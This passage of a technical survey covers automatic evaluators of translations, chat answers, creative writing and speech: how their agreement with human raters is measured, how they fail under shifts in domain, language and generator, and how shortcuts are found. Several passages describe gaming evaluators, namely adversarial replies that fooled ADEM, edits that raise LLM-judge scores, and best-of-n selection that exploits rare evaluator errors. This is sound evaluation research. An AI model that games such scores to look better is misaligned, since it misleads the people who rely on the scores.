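FACET's ranking of human translations is odder. It placed translations that people had produced by correcting machine output first or second in all six language pairs where they appeared, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged thirteenth. In the two language pairs that had both kinds, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the corrected version came first and the other fifteenth. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or FACET may give higher scores to translations that follow the source closely and lower scores to the freer ones people write from scratch. FACET's developers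 had no human scores yet and couldn't tell which. The second explanation would fit the results on literary translation, where evaluators scored machine translations above the human ones that readers liked.

### Finding the errors

Machines are much worse at marking errors than at comparing systems. In the 2025 contest, evaluators had to mark each error in a translation and label it minor or major. Lavie and colleagues scored them character by character, with half credit for a correctly marked character with the wrong severity. Precision is the credit earned as a share of what the evaluator marked, recall is the credit as a share of what the annotator marked, and F1 combines the two:

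F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks "Monday" as a major error in "The board postponed its meeting until Monday", and the evaluator marks "until Monday" as a minor one. The two spans share six characters, which get half credit because the severities differ, for a total of 3. Precision is therefore 3/12, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 33%, even though the evaluator found the mistake.

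The best entry, Google's GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5%. Lavie and colleagues give 47.5% as the average for a second human annotator, but their figures for the 14 language pairs with a second annotator average only 40%. Four of those pairs raise the human average considerably: English to Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri. Annotators in these pairs often marked an entire segment as wrong, for example because it was in the wrong dialect or script, and two people can easily agree on that. In the other ten pairs, the second annotator averaged 27%, which is poor agreement but still clearly better than the best machine's average of about 11%.

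The ranking of the automatic evaluators depends on how the scores are averaged. GemSpanEval's 13.5% comes from pooling all the characters in a language pair, which gives long errors the most weight. If each segment counts equally, GemSpanEval stays at 13.5%, while AIP, a prompted judge based on OpenAI's o3, rises from 11.6% to 30.3% and ranks first. Human agreement also rises, to well above 60%.

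In October 2026 a judge called ORBIT, which combines several models, reportedly reached a span F1 of 52.1, while experts reached 45.5 against each other. ORBIT's score can't be compared directly with the 13.5% from a year earlier, because "span F1" has several meanings. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), for instance, pairs each predicted error with one that an annotator marked and counts matched errors instead of characters. If such a rule accepts any overlap and ignores severity, marking "until Monday" when the annotator marked only "Monday" scores 100% instead of 33%. Scores also depend on the languages, annotators and translation systems, as the four unusual language pairs in the 2025 contest show. Comparing machines with experts within one study is safer. On that basis ORBIT's result is still impressive, since no evaluator in 2025 came close to the second annotator on average.

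Small gains can also depend on the scoring rule. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that finds errors in translations into Arabic dialects. Slightly widening the passages it marks as errors raised its score by 0.009 under the contest's rule, which counts overlapping characters, but by only 0.002 under a rule that matches whole errors.

The same project tested a consensus of all eleven systems in the contest. It scored 0.490, slightly below the 0.498 of the project's own entry. A consensus can help decide which proposed errors are real, but it can't recover an error that none of the models detected.

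### Chat answers and creative writing

By late 2024 the best reward models for chatbots scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues released a harder successor, RewardBench 2, in 2025. It has models choose among four answers instead of two, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Much of the test covers mathematics, factual accuracy and following precise instructions, where correctness doesn't depend on what people prefer, so a high score only partly reflects agreement with human taste.

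Judging creative writing depends more directly on taste. LitBench (Fein et al., 2025) collected pairs of stories from Reddit and used readers' votes to decide which was better. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73% of 2,480 test pairs, while evaluators trained on about 44,000 similar pairs agreed on 78%. Training on human choices therefore still helped when many were available from the same community, although votes also reflect things other than quality, such as when a story was posted.

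WritingPreferenceBench (2025), from Ying and colleagues, is less encouraging. It has 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in eight genres. The texts in each pair are similar in length, correctness and factual accuracy, so evaluators can't rely much on those differences. Standard reward models picked the text people preferred 52.7% of the time on average, and language models prompted to act as judges did so 53.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The best result, 81.8%, came from a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Accuracy also varied widely by genre, and some models scored far below 50% in some genres. The models in all three of these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

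### What "human-level" can mean

A claim that an evaluator has reached human level usually means that it agrees with a person about as well as a second person does. This standard is easier to meet when people agree less with each other. For English to Japanese, the second annotator in 2025 matched the first with an F1 of 12.0%, and AIP scored 10.1%. For English to Maasai, the second annotator reached 93.4% and the best machine 35.4%. AIP comes close to human level in Japanese mainly because the two annotators marked such different things.

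An evaluator can also agree with annotators about as well as they agree with each other, yet make mistakes that none of them would make. Suppose a set of translations contains 4 obvious errors, which every annotator marks, and 8 doubtful ones, each of which an annotator marks half the time. An annotator then marks 8 errors on average, and two annotators have 6 in common, for an F1 of 75%. An evaluator that marks all the doubtful errors but always misses one of the obvious ones, such as a wrong number, marks 11 errors and has 7 in common with an annotator, for an F1 of 74%.

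A fairer test compares the evaluator and individual people with the same independent standard, such as the average rating from a separate panel. *Hy-MT3* comes close to this test by using expert-revised scores as the standard. Against those scores, the judge beat the average annotator but not the best three of the ten. The main rankings of the 2025 contest do not include this comparison for quality scores because the second set of human ratings arrived too late for a full analysis.

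An evaluator that passes this test on single outputs may still be worse than people at comparing systems. Suppose a rater's scores have a typical random error of 15 points per translation. The evaluator's typical random error is 10 points, but it also scores one system 5 points too low. On a single translation from that system, the evaluator's typical error is √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11 points, so it is more accurate than the rater. Averaged over 400 translations, the rater's error shrinks to 15/√400 = 0.75 points, while the evaluator's stays at about 5. If FACET's low ranking of translations written from scratch is a bias of this kind, scoring more of them will not correct it.

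## Testing on new domains, languages and generators

Most published agreement figures come from material that resembles the evaluator's training ratings. In practice people also use evaluators on medical leaflets, on languages for which nobody has rated any translations, and on the output of models released last week. These shifts tend to cause different failures:

| What changes | What the training ratings lack | How the failure usually shows |
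|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The field's terms, style and typical errors | Lower agreement on single outputs, though the scores look normal |
| Language or medium | Good and bad examples in that language, or of that kind of recording | Scores at the wrong level, and high scores for output in the wrong language |
| Generator | Outputs this good, or errors of this kind | Good systems become hard to rank, or one system is consistently overrated |

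Test data often differs from the training data in more than one of domain, language and generator. A test can show which change reduced agreement with human ratings only if it holds the others fixed. Optimising a generator against the evaluator's score causes a further shift in the content being rated.

### Better and different generators

To simulate generators that improve, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT mostly on low-rated translations and tested it mostly on high-rated ones. Both sets came from WMT's 2017 contest, where each translation had 15 adequacy ratings, so noise in the ratings had little effect. A skew factor controlled how far apart the ratings in the two sets were. At the highest setting, 3.0, the training set consisted of bad translations and the test set of excellent ones, and only 11.9% of the original 5,344 training examples remained.

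Skewing only the test set lowered every metric's agreement with human ratings, including BLEU's and BERTScore's, as expected from range restriction. Skewing the training set affects only BLEURT, because the other two use no ratings. Without its pretraining on altered Wikipedia sentences, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a skew of 1.0 and below sentence-level BLEU at 1.5. With the pretraining, it fell behind only at 3.0. The altered sentences probably helped because they included close paraphrases, which gave BLEURT examples of good output that the skewed ratings lacked.

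The training set shrank as the skew grew, so having fewer examples may explain part of the drop in performance. Training on an equally small but unskewed sample would have separated the two causes. All the translations also came from systems of about the same period, so the simulation doesn't test the kinds of errors that a newer generator can make and older systems never made.

*MIBE* (2026) compares an evaluator's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar generators. The evaluator judges images that combine several given people or objects. All six trained versions were more accurate overall on generators represented in their training data than on new ones, but the loss varied by question, which a single average would not show. The strongest version was about as accurate on new generators when judging whether each subject was in the picture, and one version judged the subjects' appearance better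 on new generators.

### Biomedical translations

In 2022 WMT's organisers recommended learned metrics partly because they seemed robust across domains. But news and a few other kinds of text recur in WMT's data, so the test material was always fairly familiar. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested the claim on abstracts of biomedical papers. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 MQM judgements of translations in 11 language pairs, produced by 21 participants in an earlier WMT contest. The researchers also commissioned new reference translations, then had a second group mark errors in them and a third group correct those errors.

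Raw correlations on the two kinds of text are hard to compare because the mix of quality differs. Annotators found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments and 45% of the WMT segments, but the faulty biomedical segments had worse errors. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how far each metric's Kendall's tau exceeded the average for the formulas BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference). The table shows the average difference for each kind of metric.

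| Kind of metric | Lead on WMT text | Lead on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no training on ratings (BERTScore, Prism) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Learned evaluator (COMET, UniTE, BLEURT) | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Prompted judge (GEMBA) | 0.11 | 0.00 |

All seven learned evaluators lost part of their lead over formula-based metrics, and one did worse than those metrics. A version of COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text. The prompted judges lost even more, but they used an early GPT model, so this is weak evidence about judges that use current models.

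The comparison assumes that the formulas work equally well on both kinds of text, but the unusually good biomedical references may have made them work better on biomedical text. If so, the learned evaluators would have lost some of their lead without getting any worse.

A second experiment does not need this assumption. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with biomedical ratings and tested it on other biomedical segments:

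| Biomedical ratings added | Tau on WMT text | Tau on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.334 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| 500 | 0.319 | 0.302 |
| 1,000 | 0.317 | 0.313 |
| 6,000 | 0.297 | 0.328 |

Retraining on added ratings improved COMET on this medical text, and 1,000 ratings gave more than half the gain that 6,000 did. Some of the improvement may come from learning these annotators' habits rather than anything about medicine. Retraining also made COMET worse on WMT text, so a team that scores both kinds of text should test the retrained model on both.

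Further pretraining COMET's underlying language model on biomedical text slightly lowered its tau, from 0.287 to 0.282. The same change raised the tau of BERTScore, which uses the same language model, from 0.227 to 0.243. COMET's weakness on biomedical text therefore seems to come from its training on ratings. After one pass through the DA ratings, its tau was already lower on biomedical text (0.282) than on WMT text (0.324), and seven more passes widened the gap from 0.042 to 0.071.

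The BLEURT paper also found that an evaluator can adapt to a new task with modest data. The test used WebNLG, which has 4,677 rated pairs in which systems had turned database facts into sentences. After training on WMT ratings but no WebNLG ratings, BLEURT roughly matched BERTScore. A plain BERT model needed about a third of the WebNLG data to overtake the older metrics on most of the rated qualities.

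### The same annotators across domains

The biomedical and WMT ratings came from different annotators judging different systems, and either difference could affect a metric's agreement with human ratings. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) removed both differences. For each of three language pairs, the same annotators rated the same six systems on news and on two technical subjects that WMT's ratings do not cover. Their dataset, CD-ESA, contains 18,800 error-span annotations.

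The metrics' apparent robustness on technical texts mostly disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for differences between annotators. Before that, the metrics' agreement with people on single segments, which reached 0.69 at best, had held up surprisingly well on these texts. Averaging several people's annotations raised agreement between annotators by up to 0.11 and gave the metrics a less noisy target. On chemistry text, the metrics then reached 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for people.

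An evaluator's agreement with human raters can hide a problem even when it is stable across domains. Suppose an evaluator orders 64% of pairs as a rater does, on both news and chemistry, while a second rater matches the first on 66% of the news pairs and 80% of the chemistry pairs. The evaluator is almost as good as a person on news but much worse on chemistry, because the chemistry pairs are easier to judge and it does no better on them. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement between people alongside every comparison across domains.

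The biomedical study tests whether training on ratings still gives an advantage over simple formulas, while CD-ESA measures how much the metrics miss of what people agree on. Together they give good evidence that metrics developed on WMT data lose accuracy on specialised text. Only the biomedical study traces the loss to the ratings used in training. Neither study supports going back to BLEU, because COMET still beat it on medical text. The results cover three technical subjects, and CD-ESA has only six systems per language pair, so the size of the loss elsewhere is uncertain.

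Agreement can fall much further when the new material needs a different approach to translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) examines Russian subtitles containing memes, which often need rewriting to make sense in English. Three reference-free neural metrics had correlations near or below zero with a human evaluation. They tended to score translations made without help highest and those made with an analysis of the meme lowest, the reverse of the human ranking. They scored literal versions higher, as metrics also do with idioms. But this was a hard test, because the human evaluation covered only the meme passages and was guided by an approved translation that the metrics did not have.

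### Languages with few ratings

An evaluator trained on human ratings learns how good translations into a language usually are, as well as what makes one translation better than another. In WMT's data up to 2023, the average DA score ranges from 51 for German to Czech to 91 for Hindi to Bengali. These averages depend on which systems entered, so they are weak evidence about the languages themselves.

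Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, showed that changing the ratings used to train COMET shifts its scores. They trained versions without either the highest or the lowest quarter of the ratings for one language pair, then scored the same translations with each. English-to-Chinese translations averaged 0.770 with all the ratings, 0.789 without the lowest quarter and 0.751 without the highest. Removing the lowest Chinese ratings also raised the scores of German translations from 0.770 to 0.783, although the German ratings had not changed.

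A score of 0.77 can therefore mean different things in different languages. For a language with no ratings, the level of the scores depends on what the evaluator learned from other languages. The evaluator may still rank translations well, as MetricX and COMET did for Esperanto, but a threshold for publication would need checking against new ratings. WMT's 2026 contest extended such tests to new target languages, including Armenian, Belarusian, Indonesian, Kazakh, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). The contest also gave systems instructions on how to translate, so the best translation of a sentence can now depend on text that older evaluators do not take as input.

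### Output in the wrong language

Evaluators can also fail on a well-covered language if the generator writes in a different one. Zouhar and colleagues took English sentences that needed Russian translations and had COMET-22 score several wrong outputs against the Russian references:

| Output scored as a Russian translation | Average COMET-22 score |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
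| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Unrelated Russian sentence | 0.463 |
| Nothing | 0.316 |

COMET's language model gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. This helps COMET compare a translation with its source, but it also means that when the target language is Russian, a good Ukrainian translation scores like a slightly flawed Russian one. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running language-identification software first and setting the score to 0 for output in the wrong language.

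The problem became common in WMT's 2025 contest, where some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages in place of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. These systems had passed an automatic filter before people rated them. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, which they defined as those the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

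| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 | 42 | 13 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 12 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 | 9 |
| Evaluator that sees only the source | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

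For Serbian, the second annotator scored 12 points higher than the best prompted judge and more than 30 points higher than the learned evaluators in the table. The Arabic results look better than they are because about 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety, so labelling every translation a catastrophe would give an F1 of about 75% (2 × 0.6 / 1.6). MetricX-25 scored only 77%, even though its input names the variety wanted.

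The explanation for the Icelandic and Russian columns is instead that people disagreed about which translations were catastrophic. The prompted judges matched the first annotator slightly better than the second annotator did. The evaluators' clear failures were in the languages where people easily saw the fault.

These figures overstate how well the evaluators would work in practice, because Lavie and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each one its best F1 on the test data, whereas a company would have to set the threshold in advance. The low Serbian result for chrF is surprising, since a translation in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Either some of the catastrophes had other causes, or annotators gave some translations in the wrong script more than 10 points. Software can check a text's script directly, without using a quality score.

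### Speech

Speech evaluators have to score new kinds of recordings as well as the output of new generators. Their training ratings usually come from listeners who rate each recording as bad (1), poor (2), fair (3), good (4) or excellent (5), a method called absolute category rating. The evaluators learn to predict the average rating, or mean opinion score (MOS). Two recordings can have low scores for unrelated reasons, such as background noise on a telephone line and a robotic synthetic voice.

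*SCOREQ* (Ragano, Skoglund and Hines, 2024) tested evaluators on recordings like those in their training data and on other kinds. The table gives Pearson's correlation with MOS on two sets of telephone speech and two of synthetic speech.

| Evaluator | Trained on | Telephone 1 | Telephone 2 | Synthetic 1 | Synthetic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | Telephone | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| wav2vec 2.0, squared error | Telephone | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
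| SCOREQ | Telephone | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NORESQA-MOS | Synthetic | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

NISQA and NORESQA-MOS each did much better on their own kind of speech, so the drop isn't simply due to one kind being harder. The systems in the second and third rows use the same pretrained speech model, wav2vec 2.0, and the same training recordings, and differ only in how they use the ratings.

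Ordinary regression requires the right number at the end but puts no direct constraint on how the model arranges recordings internally. Ragano and colleagues found that its vectors tended to group recordings by type of damage. A new type of damage may then fall outside the groups on which the last layer learned to predict MOS. SCOREQ instead trains on triples of recordings:

1. Take one recording as the anchor, and call the one with the closer rating p and the other n. If the anchor has a MOS of 2.0 and the others have 1.5 and 3.0, p is the one with 1.5.
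2. Measure the distance D from the anchor's vector to each of the other two.
3. Compute the loss, max(0, D(anchor, p) − D(anchor, n) + m), where the margin m is how much closer p should be than n.
4. After training on all the valid triples in each batch, freeze the model and fit a linear layer that turns its vectors into MOS predictions.

SCOREQ's training compares an anchor recording with p, a recording whose rating is close to the anchor's, and n, one whose rating is further away. If p is at a distance of 0.8 from the anchor, n is at 0.5 and the margin m is 0.2, the loss is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5, and training moves p closer to the anchor and n further away. Recordings with similar ratings end up near each other, even if one was degraded by noise and the other by an echo. On a set of internet calls, the correlation between mean opinion score (MOS) and distance from clean speech was 0.80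 for SCOREQ's vectors and 0.53 for those from ordinary regression.

The advantage was smaller in the other direction. When Ragano and colleagues trained both versions on synthetic speech and tested them on nine sets of other recordings, the average correlation was 0.76 with squared error and 0.79 with SCOREQ. On the hardest of these sets, SCOREQ reached only 0.44, so even a model trained with a better loss needs to be tested on new material.

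The project also measured average error, but only after fitting a straight line between predictions and ratings on each test set. This is standard practice in speech research because listeners in different tests use the scale differently. A company scoring a new kind of recording has no ratings to fit the line to, so its errors could be considerably larger.

### Why equally accurate evaluators diverge

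The two versions of wav2vec 2.0 differed by at most 0.01 on the telephone sets but by 0.13 on the second synthetic set. A test on familiar material cannot predict this larger gap, because many different ways of computing a score give the same answers on such material.

Suppose two evaluators rate translations using accuracy a and fluency f. Evaluator A computes 0.8a + 0.2f, and evaluator B computes 0.2a + 0.8f. In the old test set, each translation is either both accurate and fluent or neither.

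| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator, good | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Old generator, poor | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New generator, fluent but wrong | 30 | 95 | 43 | 82 |

The scores from A and B differ by 0.6 × (a − f), which is zero whenever accuracy (a) equals fluency (f), as it does in the old generators' outputs. Ten thousand more examples from those generators would not distinguish A from B, but one sentence from the new generator does, because its accuracy and fluency differ. Real evaluators combine hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can agree on familiar outputs and differ on new ones in many more ways.

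Žliobaitė's *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) demonstrates the effect with models that estimate air temperature instead of rating text. The two simple models used different but overlapping sets of chemical and humidity sensors. Žliobaitė trained both on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, after the sensors' behaviour had drifted. The models had similar average errors in both periods and similar sensitivity to added noise. But on the later data, the difference between their estimates changed systematically with temperature, so swapping one model for the other would have changed the measured pattern. Žliobaitė chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different signals, and two copies of one evaluator might differ less.

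A team training its own evaluator should train several versions and compare their scores on the new material before choosing one. A team using a ready-made evaluator can compare it with another of a different design. This requires no human ratings, and the outputs on which the evaluators disagree most are good ones for a person to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because evaluators trained on the same ratings can make the same mistake.

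### A small shift test

A team can test for a shift with a few hundred inputs. The numbers below are for a translation team moving from news to another subject, but the steps are the same for a new language or generator.

1. **Change one thing.** Draw 100 news texts and 100 texts on the new subject at random from real work, and translate all of them with the same four systems. To test a new generator instead, keep the texts fixed and compare old generators with new ones.
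2. **Remove duplicates.** Match the texts by content, as Zhang and colleagues did for captions, against any training data that is public.
3. **Collect ratings.** Have the same two people rate all 800 translations, with the subjects mixed together. At the 34 seconds per segment that annotators needed in the first ESA study, the 1,600 ratings would take about 15 hours, and longer for paragraphs.
4. **Plant known failures.** Add 20 outputs in the wrong language or script, 20 empty ones and 20 with a sentence deleted. Natural omissions are a poor substitute. On WMT's 2025 data, Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of only 0.20 between annotators for missing content, and 0.07 to 0.15 between prompted judges and annotators.
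5. **Score everything.** Run the evaluator, a second evaluator of a different kind and a simple baseline such as chrF if there are references.
6. **Compare with people.** For each text, compute how often the evaluator orders two translations as the first rater does, and how often the second rater does. Then swap the raters and average. The result to watch is the gap between the evaluator and the second rater, and how much it grows on the new subject.
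7. **Check the level.** Put the evaluator's and the raters' scores on the same scale, then compute the average error for each system and try out any planned threshold.
8. **Compute an interval.** Bootstrap by text to get an interval for the change in the gap.

A test of this size can detect only large changes. If the gap between evaluator and rater has a standard deviation of 0.30 across texts, the mean gap has a standard error of 0.03 on each set of 100. The change in the mean gap between sets then has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, which gives a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points. Halving that interval takes four times as many texts. Similarly, an evaluator that catches all 20 planted failures of one kind could still miss up to 14% of such failures, because an evaluator with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

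If the interval runs from −2 to 14 points, the team has not shown that the evaluator is safe to use on the new subject and should collect ratings for more texts before relying on single scores. Scores that are consistently too high or too low are easier to fix, because the team can use the same ratings to correct them. The team can act on failures on the planted examples without further statistics. For example, if the evaluator gives a high score to text in the wrong script, the team should add a separate check for the script before using any scores.

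## Finding shortcuts and optimising the score safely

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with quality in the training ratings but isn't part of it. Longer summaries may have scored well because the weakest systems stopped too early, and fluent translations may have done so because the fluent systems of the time were usually accurate too. Some source sentences are easy to translate, so an evaluation model can predict a good score from the source alone.

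Fitting an evaluator to ratings gives such cues weight whenever they improve the predictions. Suppose an output's quality q and its length l, both measured from their averages, each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The evaluator can't observe quality directly. It has a signal a = q + e, where e is random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The linear prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

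ŷ = 0.39a + 0.37l

Length gets almost as much weight as the signal for quality. Using it also raises the prediction's correlation with quality to 0.78, from 0.71 for the signal alone. A developer who chose between the two evaluators by their agreement with people would therefore pick the one that uses length as a shortcut, and more ratings of the same kind would only make the estimates of the two weights more precise. The shortcut does harm when length no longer tracks quality. For example, padding an output by one standard deviation of length raises its score by 0.37 without improving its quality.

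### Sentinel metrics

One way to look for shortcuts is to build a sentinel metric, an evaluator that can rely only on shortcuts because it is deliberately built without information that a fair judgement needs. WMT's 2025 contest included two, both trained on earlier WMT ratings. One was given only the source and the other only the translation. If either had placed near the top, the contest would have been rewarding something other than the ability to compare a translation with its source.

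Lavie and colleagues report that both ranked low, as they had hoped, even though the second sentinel beat CometKiwi. That sentinel had the advantage of more recent training ratings, which run to 2022, while CometKiwi's come mostly from 2017 to 2019.

A team can make its own sentinel by training a second copy of its evaluator on the outputs alone. If the full evaluator reaches a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and the copy reaches 0.45, most of the agreement on that test set doesn't depend on the input. The evaluator might still use the input well, but the team can't tell from this test set.

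### Controlled edits and the case of ADEM

Sentinels show that a shortcut is available. To find out whether an evaluator relies on it, a tester can change one thing about an output and watch the score. Take a source sentence that means "The board postponed its meeting until Friday":

| Edit | Result | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact | The board postponed its meeting until Monday. | Fall |
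| Reword | The board put off its meeting until Friday. | Stay about the same |
| Add filler | The board postponed its meeting until Friday. This is an important matter. | Fall, or at least not rise |
| Reverse the words | Friday until meeting its postponed board the. | Fall a long way |

These tests need no new ratings, because the tester knows in advance which way the score ought to move.

ADEM, an early evaluator of dialogue, matched human ratings much better than BLEU and other overlap metrics did. But in *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Ananya Sai and colleagues attacked it with a series of altered replies and found that reversing the word order was enough to confuse it. They also devised an attack that made ADEM rate a reply generator favourably.

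The cause lies partly in ADEM's formula. It turns the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate reply into vectors c, r and v, and computes

score = (cᵀMv + rᵀNv − α) / β

where M and N are matrices fitted to the ratings and α and β are constants. For a given conversation and reference, this is a linear function of v. There is therefore one direction in which moving the candidate's vector always raises the score, whatever happens to the reply. Later evaluators have more flexible formulas, which removes this particular weakness but offers no guarantee against others.

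### Challenge sets

A challenge set gathers many such cases around known weaknesses. *ACES* (2022) focuses on accuracy errors in translation, because neural systems had become so fluent that their remaining mistakes were often in the meaning. It covers MQM's accuracy categories and combines artificial examples, older test sets and human-annotated examples. It keeps easy cases as well as hard ones. The easy cases reveal nothing new about a good evaluator, but they can show that a new version has become worse at something the old one handled.

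WMT invites outside teams to write challenge sets for its evaluators. The teams submit their examples, the evaluators' developers score them, and the teams analyse the results. Two of the 2025 sets exposed clear shortcuts.

CoDrift, by Tan and colleagues, contains translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent text that has no counterpart in the source. For example, a source saying only that the board postponed its meeting until Friday might be translated as "The board postponed its meeting until Friday, and members welcomed the chance to study the budget." Tan and colleagues had a language model write several such continuations for each source, varying their length and how close they stayed to the topic. The learned evaluators CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores. MetricX's artificial training examples include sentences entirely unrelated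 to the source, but none that begin correctly and then drift, and the training evidently didn't carry over to drift. CoDrift shows that the weakness exists but not how often real translation systems trigger it, because a language model was instructed to write the drift.

GAMBIT+, by Filandrianos and colleagues, tests evaluators for gender bias. Its English, Turkish and Finnish sources mention a person's job without specifying gender, and its eleven target languages have grammatical gender. Each source has two translations that differ only in whether the worker is a man or a woman, so an unbiased evaluator should score them almost equally. All ten evaluators in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. Most scored the masculine version higher overall, but the feminine version often scored higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

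With nearly 290,000 items, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The normalised gap was below 4% for one family of COMET-style evaluators, above 70% for an evaluator called rankedCOMET and above 100% for UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns it. RankedCOMET replaces COMET-22's scores with ranks, which can turn a tiny difference in score into a large one, so its gap may exaggerate the bias in the underlying model. The COMET-style family's small gaps show that a learned evaluator need not have a large bias of this kind.

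A smaller set, MSLC25, tests evaluators on empty strings, text in mixed or wrong languages, and variant English spellings. Some evaluators again gave unexpected scores. Lavie and colleagues conclude that developers should test such corner cases before releasing an evaluator.

### Agreeing with people and resisting manipulation

An evaluator that agrees with people on ordinary outputs may still be easy to game. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings. It is strategically aligned if nobody can raise the score, or keep it level with less work, by changing a text without adding relevant information.

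The tests covered peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Degradations removed or corrupted content, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and should have lowered the score. Manipulations changed the presentation, for instance by adding filler, rephrasing the text or stating every claim more strongly, and should not have raised it.

None of their metrics was fitted to human ratings. Four were prompted judges that compare a text with a reference. The others estimate how much information the text shares with the reference. GEM, for example, measures how much more probable the reference y becomes to a language model once the model has the candidate x:

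score = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

TVD-MI is a language model's score for whether the candidate and the reference describe the same item, minus its score for the candidate and an unrelated reference. A new version splits the references into single claims and checks whether the candidate supports each one. Generic praise supports claims from both references about equally, so the subtraction cancels it out.

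| Metric | Average correlation with people | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 | Degradations that failed to lower it, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 19 | 5 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 18 | 4 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 20 | 5 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 26 | 10 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 7 | 5 |
| New claim-by-claim metric | 0.28 | 0 | 3 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |

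The metrics that agreed best with people were the easiest to manipulate. The choice of language model doesn't explain this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when used as a judge but none when it answered the questions inside the information-based metrics.

In theory, changing a text without access to the reference cannot increase the information the text shares with it, but these metrics only estimate that information. If the estimate is off by at most ε on average, even for manipulated texts, a manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε, but ε is not guaranteed to be small for unusual texts.

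A metric passes a manipulation test if its score doesn't rise significantly, so a noisy or insensitive metric can get a zero in the manipulation column without being robust. This probably helped TVD-MI, which also missed 15 of the degradations. The claim-by-claim metric missed only three, which is much better evidence that it is both sensitive and robust.

Some of the judges' failures may not be mistakes. In one degradation, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new answers to medical questions from the questions alone. GPT-5-mini scored these answers about one standard deviation higher than the originals, which Xu and colleagues count as a failure, but a modern model's answers might have been better than the ones they replaced. A rephrased peer review may likewise be easier to follow. The pattern across 30 tests is still convincing, because several of the manipulations, such as adding the same empty sentences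 to every text, can hardly be improvements.

These edits were also fixed in advance. A generator trained against a metric keeps producing new outputs until some score highly, so it tests the metric harder than any fixed list of edits.

### How selection finds the holes

In best-of-n selection, a generator produces n candidates and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. If the evaluator's errors are ordinary random noise, this wastes effort but does no harm. Let quality X and error Z be independent and normally distributed. An output whose score is s points above average then has an expected quality of

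s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points above average. If candidates differ in quality with a standard deviation of 5 points and the errors have one of 10, the fraction is 25/125, so a lead of 10 points in score is worth 2 points in quality. A bigger lead is still worth more than a smaller one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that noise of this kind can therefore never explain why quality falls as the score rises.

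An evaluator's rare, large errors can escape a random check but still affect which outputs are selected. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives a perfect score to one output in a thousand, such as a piece of fluent nonsense. A random sample of 300 outputs for human checking would probably contain none of these errors. Best-of-n selection, however, would pick such an output whenever one was among the candidates, which would happen 0.4% of the time with 4 candidates, 6% with 64 and 63% with 1,000.

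Minimum Bayes risk decoding selects in a different way. It uses the candidates as references for one another and picks the one with the highest average score:

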